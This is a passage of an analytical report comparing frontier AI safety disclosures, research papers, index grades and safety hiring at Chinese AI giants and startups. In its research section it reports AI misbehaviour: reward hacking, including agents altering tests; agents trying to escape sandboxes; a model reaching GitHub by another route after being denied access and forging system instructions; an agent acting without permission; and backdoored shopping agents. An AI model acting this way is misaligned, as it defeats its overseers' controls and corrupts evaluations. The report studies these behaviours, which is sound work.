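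SemiAnalysis also did not apply the same count to American companies. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches. But American companies release small variants too, and a strict count would lower their rates as well. The 3.6 percent figure therefore shows that Chinese developers publish little, but not how far they trail their American rivals.

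### Why the rates can't rank the companies

The totals don't show whether the giants or the startups produced most of the 31 disclosures. SemiAnalysis warns against treating the rates as a safety ranking, even with a count for each company, because companies name and divide their models differently. It also did not apply a main model's result to other sizes in the same family. This reasonably avoids giving credit for tests a company never ran, but it penalises companies that release many sizes.

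The invented companies in this table show how much difference this can make.

| Invented company | Model families | Releases | Main models with a published test | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 4 | 40 (ten sizes in each family) | 4 | 10% |
| Startup | 4 | 4 (one size in each family) | 2 | 50% |

The giant published a test for every one of its main models, while the startup did so for only half of its main models. The giant also published twice as many tests as the startup. Its disclosure rate is still only one fifth of the startup's, because the rate also counts 36 releases that are other sizes of models the giant has tested.

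The giant's tests may be strong or weak evidence about those 36 releases. A smaller model usually has weaker abilities than the main one, so a test of the main model's weapons-related abilities gives a rough upper limit on the smaller model's. But the smaller model's safeguards may also be weaker, and a test of how well the main model refuses harmful requests would not show whether they are. The fairest rate is probably between 10 percent and 100 percent, depending on which risk you care about.

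The nine companies in the study averaged about 95 releases each. Alibaba's Qwen models come in many sizes, from a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a good laptop to a 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. The study's long period may also put the older companies at a disadvantage. It begins in 2021, before ChatGPT made safety testing a public issue and before Moonshot existed, so one of them can have years of untested releases that a newer startup doesn't.

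The companies have also made too few disclosures to support fine distinctions. The nine companies published nine results at launch between them, so publishing one more document could move a company several places in a ranking.

Even with these adjustments, the disclosure rate for the industry as a whole is low. For half of the 857 releases to have a relevant test, the 31 disclosures would have to cover about 14 releases each. Leaving out the 116 research models would raise the rate to at most 4.2 percent, and only if all 31 disclosures belonged to products.

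### Comparing the flagships

A fairer comparison uses each company's flagship, its most capable general model. Every company has one, no matter how many small versions it releases, and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in the flagship.

The most demanding standard is to publish dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control for a frontier text model. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer, whether giant or startup, had done this for a model it had released. The period it covered includes the releases of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in July 2026 and Tencent's Hy4 Preview on 29 August. Both companies could have paid for tests in all three areas with a tiny part of their research budgets.

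The document that came closest accompanied Zhipu's GLM-5.3, according to SecurityLab. Zhipu is one of the poorest companies in the comparison by revenue, which fits poorly with the cash version of the economic-constraint hypothesis, which predicts that the richest companies will publish the most.

However, GLM-5.3 may also be an example of a company doing more safety work once it has money. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, before its $4 billion share issue, and seems to have released GLM-5.3 after the share issue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), the newsletter of a Beijing-based safety organisation, was covering the new model's staged release by 10 September. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a few weeks is very little time to hire people and build a new testing programme.

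GLM-5.3 was also more dangerous than its predecessor, and a simpler explanation is that this gave Zhipu a stronger reason to test it for cyber risks, however much money the company had. Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by Willison, report that GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4 percent of trials on a hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 never did. If money made the difference, Zhipu's testing of its next releases should also extend to biological risks and loss of control, but if the company was responding to one alarming ability, its testing might stay limited to hacking.

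The newest startup models came out after SemiAnalysis finished its count. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 in November and said it would release the weights after "necessary safety hardening." Under the study's rules, that statement would not count as a safety disclosure, because Zhipu promised work without reporting a result. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index of model ability, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A startup can no longer justify a lack of testing by saying that its model is far behind those of the American developers that publish dangerous-capability results.

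The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its systems acted as an agent without permission. This is frontier safety work because it concerns whether a model does what its developers intend. So although Zhipu leads in published capability tests, it does not lead in every area of safety work.

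### Alibaba and Zhipu in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index gives the most direct comparison between a giant and a startup, but it compares only one of each. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, and each used a fixed standard to grade the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the grades for each domain and then averaged the domains to get an overall score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

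The institute chose companies mainly by their models' April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard. The only Chinese developers it selected were Alibaba's cloud division, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

| Domain, summer 2026 | Alibaba Cloud | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
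| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall grade and score | D- (0.87) | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) |

Alibaba and Zhipu have nearly the same overall score, even though Alibaba's revenue is hundreds of times larger. Zhipu's lead of 0.01 is meaningless because both scores are based on a few people's judgments.

Risk assessment matters most here because it covers the things a richer company could most easily buy: tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Both companies got an F, and the institute says they offered little or nothing of substance to assess. The reviewers graded evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so they did not see GLM-5.3.

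The two companies' best grades were for current harms. Much of that domain consists of standard benchmarks on harmful answers, privacy and similar problems, which overlap with the content safety work that Chinese law requires. A passable grade there and an F for risk assessment are what you would expect from companies that do little safety work beyond what is required. The institute similarly attributes both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, not to independent leadership on safety.

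Alibaba's only advantage is in governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers. Alibaba got a D- and Zhipu an F, but Zhipu's grade partly reflects a lack of evidence, since some reviewers found little to evaluate. The reviewers also criticized Alibaba, citing retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. A company's treatment of whistleblowers affects whether staff will speak up about dangerous models, but the difference in grades doesn't show that Alibaba spends more on safety research.

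In April 2026 the institute sent every company a survey of 35 questions about matters such as safety teams, outside testing and whistleblowing. Zhipu answered it and Alibaba did not. Answering would have taken Alibaba's staff a few days, so it must have had a reason other than cost, such as legal caution or a lack of interest in an American nonprofit's rankings. Answering may have raised Zhipu's grades, because the reviewers used the survey as evidence and counted participation as an indicator.

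The index relies mainly on public information, so it has the same weakness as the SemiAnalysis count. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does poor safety work from one that says little about it. The index's omissions are an even bigger problem for comparing rich and poor firms. It doesn't grade ByteDance or Tencent, which can spend much more on safety than Zhipu. It also leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, and Zhipu may be unusually open for a startup, since the reviewers described it as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

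Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index can't show whether the richer companies do more safety work than the startups. It scores developers on how much they disclose about such things as training data, computing power and the use of their models, and its 2025 edition covered Alibaba and DeepSeek but none of the three startups. The index is also broader than frontier safety, so a developer could score well by describing its training data in detail without ever testing whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

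The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough check on whether Zhipu improved as it raised money. In the December 2025 edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025), which used evidence up to 8 November, Zhipu got a D overall and Alibaba a D-. Alibaba failed on safety frameworks, according to Asia Financial. Zhipu raised money in its January listing, but by the summer its overall grade had slipped to a D-. Alibaba stayed at D- overall and rose from an F to a D- on frameworks.

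Zhipu's decline counts slightly against the idea that a lack of money was holding it back. But the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, and the summer evidence ended only five months after the listing, when Zhipu's finances were still tight. The next edition should be a better test because it will cover the months after the $4 billion share issue, when Zhipu could comfortably afford a testing team.

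## Research papers on alignment and severe risks

Alibaba and Zhipu got almost identical grades for their public record on safety. Research papers might show a clearer difference, because a paper can take months of skilled work and no regulator requires it. If a lack of money limits safety work, the richer companies should publish far more than the startups.

The richer companies are ahead on a simple count of the best-documented papers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are all credited on standalone safety papers, while the startups have mostly described their findings in reports on new models. But the lead depends on a handful of papers, and other reasonable ways of counting can reverse it. Most of the leading safety research groups in China have been at universities, which suggests that much of this work can be done without a rich company.

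### How Concordia AI counts papers

The main record of Chinese research on severe AI risks is a database kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. On 14 July 2026, it released its latest report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, along with a website for exploring the papers and the groups behind them.

Concordia described its method in an earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia counted papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It included preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It sorted the papers into alignment, robustness (how well a model withstands attacks and other disturbances), systemic safety, and monitoring. Monitoring included interpretability, the study of what happens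 inside a model, and tests for hazardous abilities.

Concordia acknowledged that these rules exclude many safety papers on smaller models, and gave this as one reason why interpretability looked so weak in China. Researchers with little compute are more likely to experiment on small models, so the database may over-represent groups that can afford large ones. That would exaggerate the effect of money on safety research.

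Some of the work included under the rules also has little to do with severe risks. Systemic safety covered research on cyberattacks and the misuse of science, but also watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated text) and the detection of faked images and video. One benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, tested whether models respected Chinese values such as harmony, which is closer to content safety than to checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

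Concordia identified the leading research groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, where the senior researchers who guided the work usually appear. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers held such a position on three or more papers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating frontier risks. The last of its 21 authors is Yi Zeng, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Under the 2024 rules, the paper would count towards the threshold for his institute, but not for an employer whose only author was listed sixth.

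The threshold can also exclude company research. A company with ten papers led by ten different people would not make the list, but a university group would if one professor had supervised three student papers. The threshold is more likely to leave out work from the giants, which have many separate research teams, than from a startup with one small group of senior researchers.

### Most of the leading groups are outside the companies

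Chinese researchers produced an average of six frontier safety papers a month for seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six months. By mid-2026 they were producing 50 to 60 a month, according to Labenz, who described the database on The Cognitive Revolution.

According to the podcast's notes, this is more than a tenfold rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023. Concordia's earlier average of six a month implies a rise of about eight to ten times. Labenz guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. His range is wide, but it suggests that China is no longer a minor source of this research.

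Little of the early work came from the seven companies. Concordia identified 11 leading groups in 2024, at least seven of them at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The others included Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft's research arm in Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, so at most one group belonged to the other six companies.

Shanghai AI Lab now accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk. That would be five or six papers a month at the mid-2026 rate. The lab has a dedicated programme for safe and trustworthy AI, but it also spends money on building its own InternLM models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve at the same pace as capability. He is also senior author on *R²AI*, a 2025 paper on making AI systems resistant and resilient.

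Universities and state institutions were also early to test for severe risks. By spring 2024, Shanghai AI Lab had built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and malware. Researchers at Tianjin University had built OpenEval, which tests for signs that a model seeks power or is aware of itself. More recently, a large state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

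Universities have supplied most of the leading groups, even though ChinaTalk describes the PhD route into AI safety as underfunded. This counts against a simple version of the economic-constraint hypothesis. If students can build a weapons-risk benchmark, so can a company as rich as Tencent. Papers help academics get jobs and promotions, which gives them a reason to publish that companies lack. Labenz found that the people doing this research in China were mostly following ordinary academic careers.

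Companies are best placed to report on failures during training and on models they haven't released. University researchers can download an open-weight model and attack it or study its internal workings, but they usually can't see what went wrong while a company was training it.

### What the firms have published

ByteDance had the strongest early record of the seven firms. Its Responsible AI team wrote two papers on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put one on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The team also published work on watermarks.

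However, the researchers who did ByteDance's work were based in the United States, so Concordia left it off its map of safety research in China. ByteDance recruited them in a different labour market, and they worked near American safety organisations. Their papers show that ByteDance was willing to pay for safety research, but the papers are poor evidence of what a rich company does in China.

In Tencent's best-documented early paper, its WeChat AI team and researchers at Peking University studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a request. A shopping agent with a backdoor might work normally until a customer used a certain word, and then buy the attacker's product. The researchers tried several forms of the attack and had substantial success against agents that shop online or use software tools. This research on resistance to misuse matters more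 now that companies sell agents that act for their users.

Concordia's 2024 selection of notable papers included none from Baidu, Alibaba or any of the startups. Baidu and Tencent were among many organisations that wrote or reviewed two international testing standards that year. One included five tests for "excessive agency", meaning an AI system that takes actions it shouldn't. Helping with a standard is useful safety work that a paper count leaves out.

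The two best-documented company papers from 2026 are from Alibaba and concern reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In the classic example, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets over and over, which scored more points.

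Colville describes both Alibaba papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In June, the Qwen team examined how to reward coding agents reliably and concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective." For example, an agent rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. If the developer blocks that, further training can favour any remaining loophole.

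In September, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, tested whether agents would try to find answers by leaving a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The researchers compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try, but Qwen3.8 tried too.

The paper did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so it is evidence about what the models tend to do, which is a question of alignment, and not about whether they could escape. Alibaba also had a commercial interest in a result that made a competitor look worse. Its admission that its own model behaved the same way makes the finding more believable, but an independent group should repeat the test.

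The startups have published findings on the same problem in a different form. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early testing because more capable agents explore more aggressively. Zhipu reported that its agents used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers outside the test. MiniMax wrote in blog posts about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in the training of realistic chatbots, but didn't say whether its agents had tried to leave a sandbox.

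DeepSeek, which belongs to neither group, gave more detail than any of them. It reported that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, had tried to forge official system instructions, and had brought down internal systems. DeepSeek may have reported more failures because it looked harder for them, so a company that reports more failures isn't necessarily less careful.

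The table sorts this work by its main subject. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen requests and answers for harmful material, is mostly a content safety project.

| Firm | Work | Form | Main subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Rewarding coding agents reliably, 2026 | Paper | Alignment | Colville |
| Alibaba | Attempts to leave a sandbox, 2026 | Paper | Alignment | Colville |
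| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Filter models | Content safety | – |
| ByteDance | Unlearning, 2023–24 | Two papers | Alignment | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| ByteDance | Watermarks, 2023–24 | Paper | Identifying AI-made text | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| Tencent, with Peking University | Backdoors in agents, 2023–24 | Paper | Resistance to misuse | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
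| Moonshot | Crashes during training, 2026 | Technical report | Alignment | Colville |
| Zhipu | Agents seeking answers outside a test, 2026 | Technical report | Alignment | Colville |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in proofs and chatbots | Blog posts | Alignment | Colville |

All the 2026 alignment work in the table concerns reward hacking or agents cheating on tests. Companies have a commercial reason to study this, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests is a bad product. They can also observe much of this behavior in training runs they are already paying for, so the extra cost may be small. This work is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would pay for research that doesn't improve its products, such as measuring whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

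The table has nothing on interpretability, even though Chinese research on it has grown. One of the 2026 papers Labenz discusses, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, is about the gap between a model that merely behaves well and one whose internal workings match its behaviour. Outside researchers can do this kind of work on open-weight models such as Qwen, so Alibaba supports some safety research by releasing its models. A count of Alibaba's own papers wouldn't include this contribution.

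### The answer depends on how you count

The table lists six separate papers from three of the giants and none from the startups. This is what the cash version of the economic-constraint hypothesis predicts, but six papers in more than three years is very little for companies this rich. Four of the six date from 2023 or 2024, when the startups were new to the business or had much less money. Alibaba's two papers are the only ones recent enough to compare with the startups' latest work.

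The giants' lead also may not hold after adjusting for their size. At a rough guess, Alibaba spends 14 times as much on research as one of the startups, so one safety paper from a startup would be equivalent to about 14 from Alibaba. Alibaba published two in 2026. Relative to research spending, Moonshot's output is about seven times Alibaba's if its discussion of Kimi K3 counts as a paper, and zero if it doesn't.

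Counting safety papers as a share of all a firm's AI papers would be a more direct measure, but it would penalise the giants for working on many other things. Alibaba and Tencent also research subjects such as advertising, recommendations and video, and Baidu works on driverless cars, but this doesn't make their language models less safe. A fairer total would include only papers about large general-purpose models, though the startups' percentages would still be unstable. If a small company published ten papers in a year, one more about safety would raise its safety share by about nine percentage points.

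The ranking changes again if firms are compared by the share of their safety research that is frontier work. All the startup work in the table concerns alignment, so the startups would score 100 percent. Alibaba would score lower because of Qwen3Guard, and ByteDance because of its watermark paper. These scores don't show that the startups care more about severe risks, because the startups also have to filter content for the regulator but report that work in official filings, not research papers.

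| Measure | Group that looks better | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate papers | Giants | Very few papers, most of them from 2023–24 |
| Papers relative to research spending | Startups if technical reports count, giants if they don't | One document can reverse the result |
| Frontier work as a share of safety research | Startups | Routine content safety work rarely becomes a paper |

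The number of papers is the most useful of these measures for testing the cash version. Testing the share version requires a complete list of each firm's papers on large models, with technical reports treated the same way for every firm. Until someone compiles that list, the research record weakly supports the cash version and leaves the share version undecided.

### A paper can cost a company almost nothing

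A company's name on a paper doesn't mean that the company paid for most of the work. The author may be a student on a short internship or a professor with a part-time post at the company. If papers are counted by affiliation, the paper by WeChat AI and Peking University counts for both institutions, regardless of how much of the work Tencent funded.

Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that four full-time researchers spend six months on a paper. At $300,000 a year each, their time costs the company $600,000. A university team might write a similar paper with one company intern, who costs the company $15,000. Ten such papers would cost it $150,000, a quarter of the price of the in-house one. Differences like this could easily affect the number of papers more than any real difference between the firms' budgets.

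Different crediting rules can also reverse a ranking. For example, a large company might have nine interns who each contribute to a different university paper, each with nine authors, and are never listed near the end. A startup might write two papers entirely with its own staff. The large company leads nine to two if every paper with a company author counts, but the startup leads two to one if credit is split equally among authors, and two to zero if only the last author counts.

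| Crediting rule | Giant | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| One point for every paper with the firm's name on it | 9 | 2 |
| Each paper divided equally among its authors | 1 | 2 |
| One point if the senior authors work for the firm | 0 | 2 |

Dividing credit for each paper among its authors is probably the best of these rules for testing the hypothesis, because it comes closest to measuring how much staff time a company contributed. It doesn't count other help, however, and if the large company let the university team use its chips, a few hours of computing could be worth more than the intern's salary.

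Deciding which papers to credit to Zhipu is especially hard. The company grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and its cofounder Tang Jie is a professor there. A paper with Tang as its senior author could reasonably count for the university, the company or both. If every such paper counted for Zhipu, it might appear to do the most research of the three startups, partly because Tsinghua paid the researchers. Moonshot and MiniMax would gain much less from the same rule unless their senior staff also ran university laboratories.

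Other safety research never becomes a paper. At an event linked to the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Labenz saw a presentation on a model built from many smaller parts, called experts, which handle different kinds of input. The researchers proposed concentrating hazardous abilities in certain experts, so that a developer could switch them off or remove them. The method could matter a great deal for open-weight models, because a developer could remove those experts before releasing the model. Labenz could find no written version of the research online.

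A company may have good reasons to keep its safety research private. Publishing a successful attack on its own model could help criminals, and describing a useful training method could help competitors. A large company with a big safety team could therefore publish the same number of papers as a startup with none. Hiring records can show whether a company has a safety team even if it doesn't publish its research.

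## Safety teams, hiring and budgets

ByteDance and Zhipu both promised to expand their safety research in 2026. ByteDance announced a new safety team in October and planned to start by hiring ten researchers. In July, Zhipu's cofounder Tang Jie told staff that the startup planned to spend about ten billion, probably in yuan, on studying how AI models work internally. That is far more than ten salaries at ByteDance would cost, but so far it is only a plan. Reports on the two announcements don't include the number of people already doing this work at either company.

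### Who counts as safety staff

Frontier safety staff are people whose main job is frontier safety work. Counting job titles can easily overstate their number at a large company, because many employees there have "safety" or "security" in their titles. Most of the other jobs below are useful, but a company would need them even if its models could never help anyone make a weapon.

| Job | Main task | Frontier safety staff? |
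|---|---|---|
| Content moderator | Removes illegal or offensive material | No |
| Compliance lawyer | Prepares filings for the internet regulator | No |
| Security engineer | Protects the company's computers and customer data | Only if the main task is containing AI agents or stopping the theft of a dangerous model |
| Data worker | Collects, cleans and grades training examples | Only if the main task is testing for severe risks |
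| Red-teamer | Attacks a model to find its weaknesses | Yes, if the attacks look for weapons help, hacking ability or loss of control |
| Alignment researcher | Trains a model to behave as intended | Yes, if the work goes beyond making a chatbot follow instructions |

These rules can be hard to apply, as two ByteDance job advertisements show. The *Model Safety Analyst* would join a data team, but would also design safety evaluations and look for gaps in existing ones. The *Model Red-teaming Analyst* would ideally know about the safety problems of highly capable systems. Either job might mostly involve testing whether models help people make nerve gas, or whether they give rude answers. Both advertisements survive as copies on a job board, so they show what kinds of work ByteDance has recruited for, but not which jobs are open now.

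The word "alignment" can be similarly misleading. ByteDance once described the work of its Alignment team as instruction tuning, reward models and related training methods. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, and a reward model scores the trained model's answers so that further training can improve them. Every chatbot developer needs these methods to build a product, so counting everyone on such a team as safety staff would give ByteDance credit for ordinary product development.

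### ByteDance's data department

In August 2026, news reports described a new ByteDance department whose name apparently includes *anquan*. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, called it a department for AI data and safety, while Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* called it a unit for AI data and security. The department has the same rank as Douyin and as Seed, the unit that develops ByteDance's models.

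ByteDance's data department mainly supplies data. According to Cheng, it grew out of a team of about 100 people that ByteDance set up in 2023 and later put in charge of buying and checking training data for Seed. ByteDance began merging that team with other data groups in June 2026. The combined organisation has around 1,000 people, who set data standards and buy, synthesise, clean and evaluate data. The only safety-related staff Cheng mentions are the security and compliance people in the original team. The department's leader, Adam Wang, previously ran live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok, which is closer to content safety than to research on severe risks.

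Almost none of these 1,000 people should count as frontier safety staff without evidence about what each of them does. Counting them all because of one word in their department's name would make ByteDance look like one of the world's largest employers of AI safety researchers.

ByteDance's data budget is an example of how it treats work it considers urgent. Early in 2026, according to Cheng, the company's budget for two kinds of model was already at least $10 million, and managers could ask for more. Ten million dollars would pay 33 safety researchers $300,000 each for a year.

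### Seed's Alignment and Preparedness team

The October team is much closer to frontier safety work. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, Seed announced the department in an internal email. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Seed's existing Responsible AI team is moving into the department, along with some of its chat model staff. The department's tasks include making AI agents safer and guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

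Yan's position inside Seed could matter as much as the size of the team. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* reports that Chinese model developers have mostly left safety and alignment to company-wide compliance systems. A compliance office may see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. Yan works for the person who runs model development, so he can raise a problem while Seed can still change the training.

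Seed's recruitment post lists a wide range of research, as IT Masters Mag, a Spanish-language technology magazine, reports:

- safety training at every stage of a model's development
- automated tests for vulnerabilities
- tools for monitoring and explaining what a model does
- test environments for AI agents
- preparation for emerging risks

Seed also says it will seek independent testing and work with universities. UDN reports that the department will also write rules for how models should behave and build systems to monitor risks. Ten people would struggle to do all this, so existing staff moving into the department will presumably do much of the work.

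ByteDance Seed is advertising for "10 top researchers worldwide" to work in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The California jobs let ByteDance recruit people trained near American safety organisations, which helps if China has too few experienced candidates. The company describes the effort as a long-term investment, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

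ByteDance could afford a much larger team. Ten researchers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.025 percent of ByteDance's annual research spending, using the low guess of $12 billion. Leading AI researchers can earn far more, but even at $3 million each, the ten would cost only 0.25 percent. Seed calls the ten an initial target, so the team may grow.

Seed promised the team resources and support in line with research on frontier models. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* describes this more specifically as computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build the models. That could mean as many chips per researcher, or equal priority when teams compete for them. It probably doesn't mean that ten people will get as much computing power as everyone who trains ByteDance's main model.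 Seed didn't say how many chips the team would get, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise.

If Seed keeps it, the hypothesis that a shortage of compute limits safety work becomes less convincing. In October 2026, ByteDance was still subject to American export controls and still needed chips to serve its users. Giving chips to safety researchers under those conditions would suggest that it could have done so earlier.

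The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that ByteDance created the department because it had the money. ByteDance was already very profitable in 2023, and its profit margin had been falling for years by the time it created the department. Seed's explanation is that as models become more capable, developers need safety and alignment to deploy them widely. A poorer company could have the same commercial reason to do safety work.

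### Was Seed the first?

Several news reports call Seed the first frontier AI lab in China to create such a department. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) attributes the claim to The Paper, a state-backed newspaper. IT Home's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* cites Sina's technology news service but uses nearly the same words as UDN, which cites The Paper, so the reports may all come from one source. None of them describes a survey of how other companies organise their safety work.

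In the Chinese wording, Seed has the first *separate* department for safety and alignment, which is a narrower claim than some of the English headlines suggest. Other teams at Chinese companies, including Seed's own Responsible AI team, were already doing related work.

That older team may not have done much safety work, however. On its *Responsible AI* page, ByteDance Seed promises research towards "safe and sustainable AI", but the two papers featured there are about making agents more useful. One describes an agent with long-term memory of what it sees and hears, and the other describes an agent that finds more of the relevant academic papers than Google does. A ByteDance team with the same name published the earlier research on removing knowledge from models, so the team's interests may have changed, or the page may feature only its most popular work. Another old ByteDance advertisement,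 for a *Research Scientist* in Responsible AI, lists published machine-learning papers or success in coding contests among the preferred qualifications, but not a safety background.

Shanghai AI Lab also has a dedicated safety programme and builds its own models. Whether it was ahead of Seed in this depends on whether you count a state-backed laboratory as a frontier lab and a programme as a department. Seed may well be the first large commercial developer in China to put a separate safety department inside its main model-building unit. If so, the other giants had no such department for years despite having plenty of money, which would count against the idea that richer companies do more safety work because they have more cash. But one repeated newspaper claim is too little evidence for a conclusion about three other companies.

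### Zhipu's ten billion

In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, Tang said Zhipu plans to commit "resources on the order of ten billion" to mechanistic interpretability, according to a translation quoted in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). Researchers in this field study the calculations inside a model. If they could identify those involved in deception, for example, they might catch a model that gives reassuring answers while pursuing something else.

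Tang doesn't name a currency in the translated passage. Inferential Gap, a newsletter about AI in China, presumes that he meant 10 billion yuan, which would be about $1.5 billion. He is very unlikely to have meant US dollars, because $10 billion would be two and a half times what Zhipu had just raised from investors. The passage also doesn't say over what period the money would be spent, which greatly affects the annual budget.

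| If Zhipu spent $1.5 billion over | Cost per year | Compared with its current research spending of $640 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $500 million | 78% |
| 5 years | $300 million | 47% |
| 10 years | $150 million | 23% |

The first two rows are hard to believe for a company that also has to train new models. Zhipu's research budget may grow quickly, which would make the programme a smaller share of it. Tang may also have been including computing power and related work that another company would not call interpretability. The $1.5 billion would pay 1,000 researchers $300,000 a year for five years, so salaries alone are unlikely to use it up.

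Tang doesn't say in the quoted passage who would pay, but investors almost certainly would. They already covered most of Zhipu's research spending and were buying its new shares at the time. Inferential Gap interprets the letter partly as an attempt to justify expensive long-term research to staff and shareholders after a volatile week for the share price. If so, Tang had a reason to name an impressive figure.

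None of the ten billion is verifiably committed. Tang wrote in a letter to staff that Zhipu plans to commit it, but the letter does not bind the company as a signed contract would. Zhipu also has a poor record of keeping promises. According to Inferential Gap, an independent tracker found no evidence that Zhipu had carried out its Seoul commitments in any of the five areas by the deadline. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Zhipu starts hiring substantially for interpretability.

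However, Tang had already shown some interest in severe risks before the share issue, when Zhipu had much less to spend on them. In 2024 he signed an international statement calling AI safety a global public good, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on aligning AI systems that are more intelligent than people.

If Zhipu delivered only a tenth of the promised sum over ten years, it would spend $15 million a year. That is more than twice 1 percent of its current research budget and five times the cost of ByteDance's ten researchers at the same salary.

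The plan is the best evidence so far that more money leads to more safety work, because Zhipu announced it while raising the money. Inferential Gap also argues that access to investors made the promise more credible. But it offers a rival explanation for both the plan and the GLM-5.3 tests, which is that Zhipu's models were becoming more dangerous. Those dangers probably made the company worry about its legal position and reputation. Interpretability could also help Zhipu find faults in its products, and sceptics doubt that it has produced many practical results. A large interpretability budget could therefore improve safety less than its size suggests.

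Zhipu would face some obstacles to safety work however much it spent. The United States put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. Inferential Gap points out that this makes Western organisations warier of working with Zhipu on safety research.

### Alibaba and the other four

Alibaba has at least one named group working on safety, Alibaba AAIG, which published *Oyster-I* (2025), a paper on what it calls constructive safety alignment. The team argues that many risky questions come from people who are distressed or misinformed, not malicious, and that refusing to answer can leave them worse off. For example, a model might instead respond supportively to someone thinking about self-harm. This work is valuable, but it is mostly content safety, despite the word "alignment".

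Other parts of Alibaba, including the Qwen team, do work more closely related to severe risks. The 2026 papers on reward hacking are examples. Alibaba has also published a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content-screening tools, according to *AI Safety in China*. These publications show that several groups at Alibaba work on safety, but not how many people do so full-time. An engineer who spends one month of the year on a safety paper and the rest improving Qwen should count as about a twelfth of a safety researcher.

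There is much less evidence on Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax. The October reports on Seed include no comparable department, leader or headcount for any of them, but this is weak evidence that they have no safety researchers. IT Masters Mag calls ByteDance's announcement unusual for a major Chinese developer, so other companies may have teams they don't advertise. A compliance department could also include a few people who test for biological risks.

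Some employees at Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax have done work relevant to safety. Tencent has published research on agents, Baidu has a testing business, and Moonshot and MiniMax have reported problems in training. But the engineers who train the models could have noticed the training problems without a separate safety team.

Tencent has also shown that it can hire specialists quickly. Cheng reports that the company spent six months recruiting from ByteDance's data teams and offered some candidates three times their previous pay. Tencent could afford to make similar offers to safety researchers, though it might find fewer people with the right experience.

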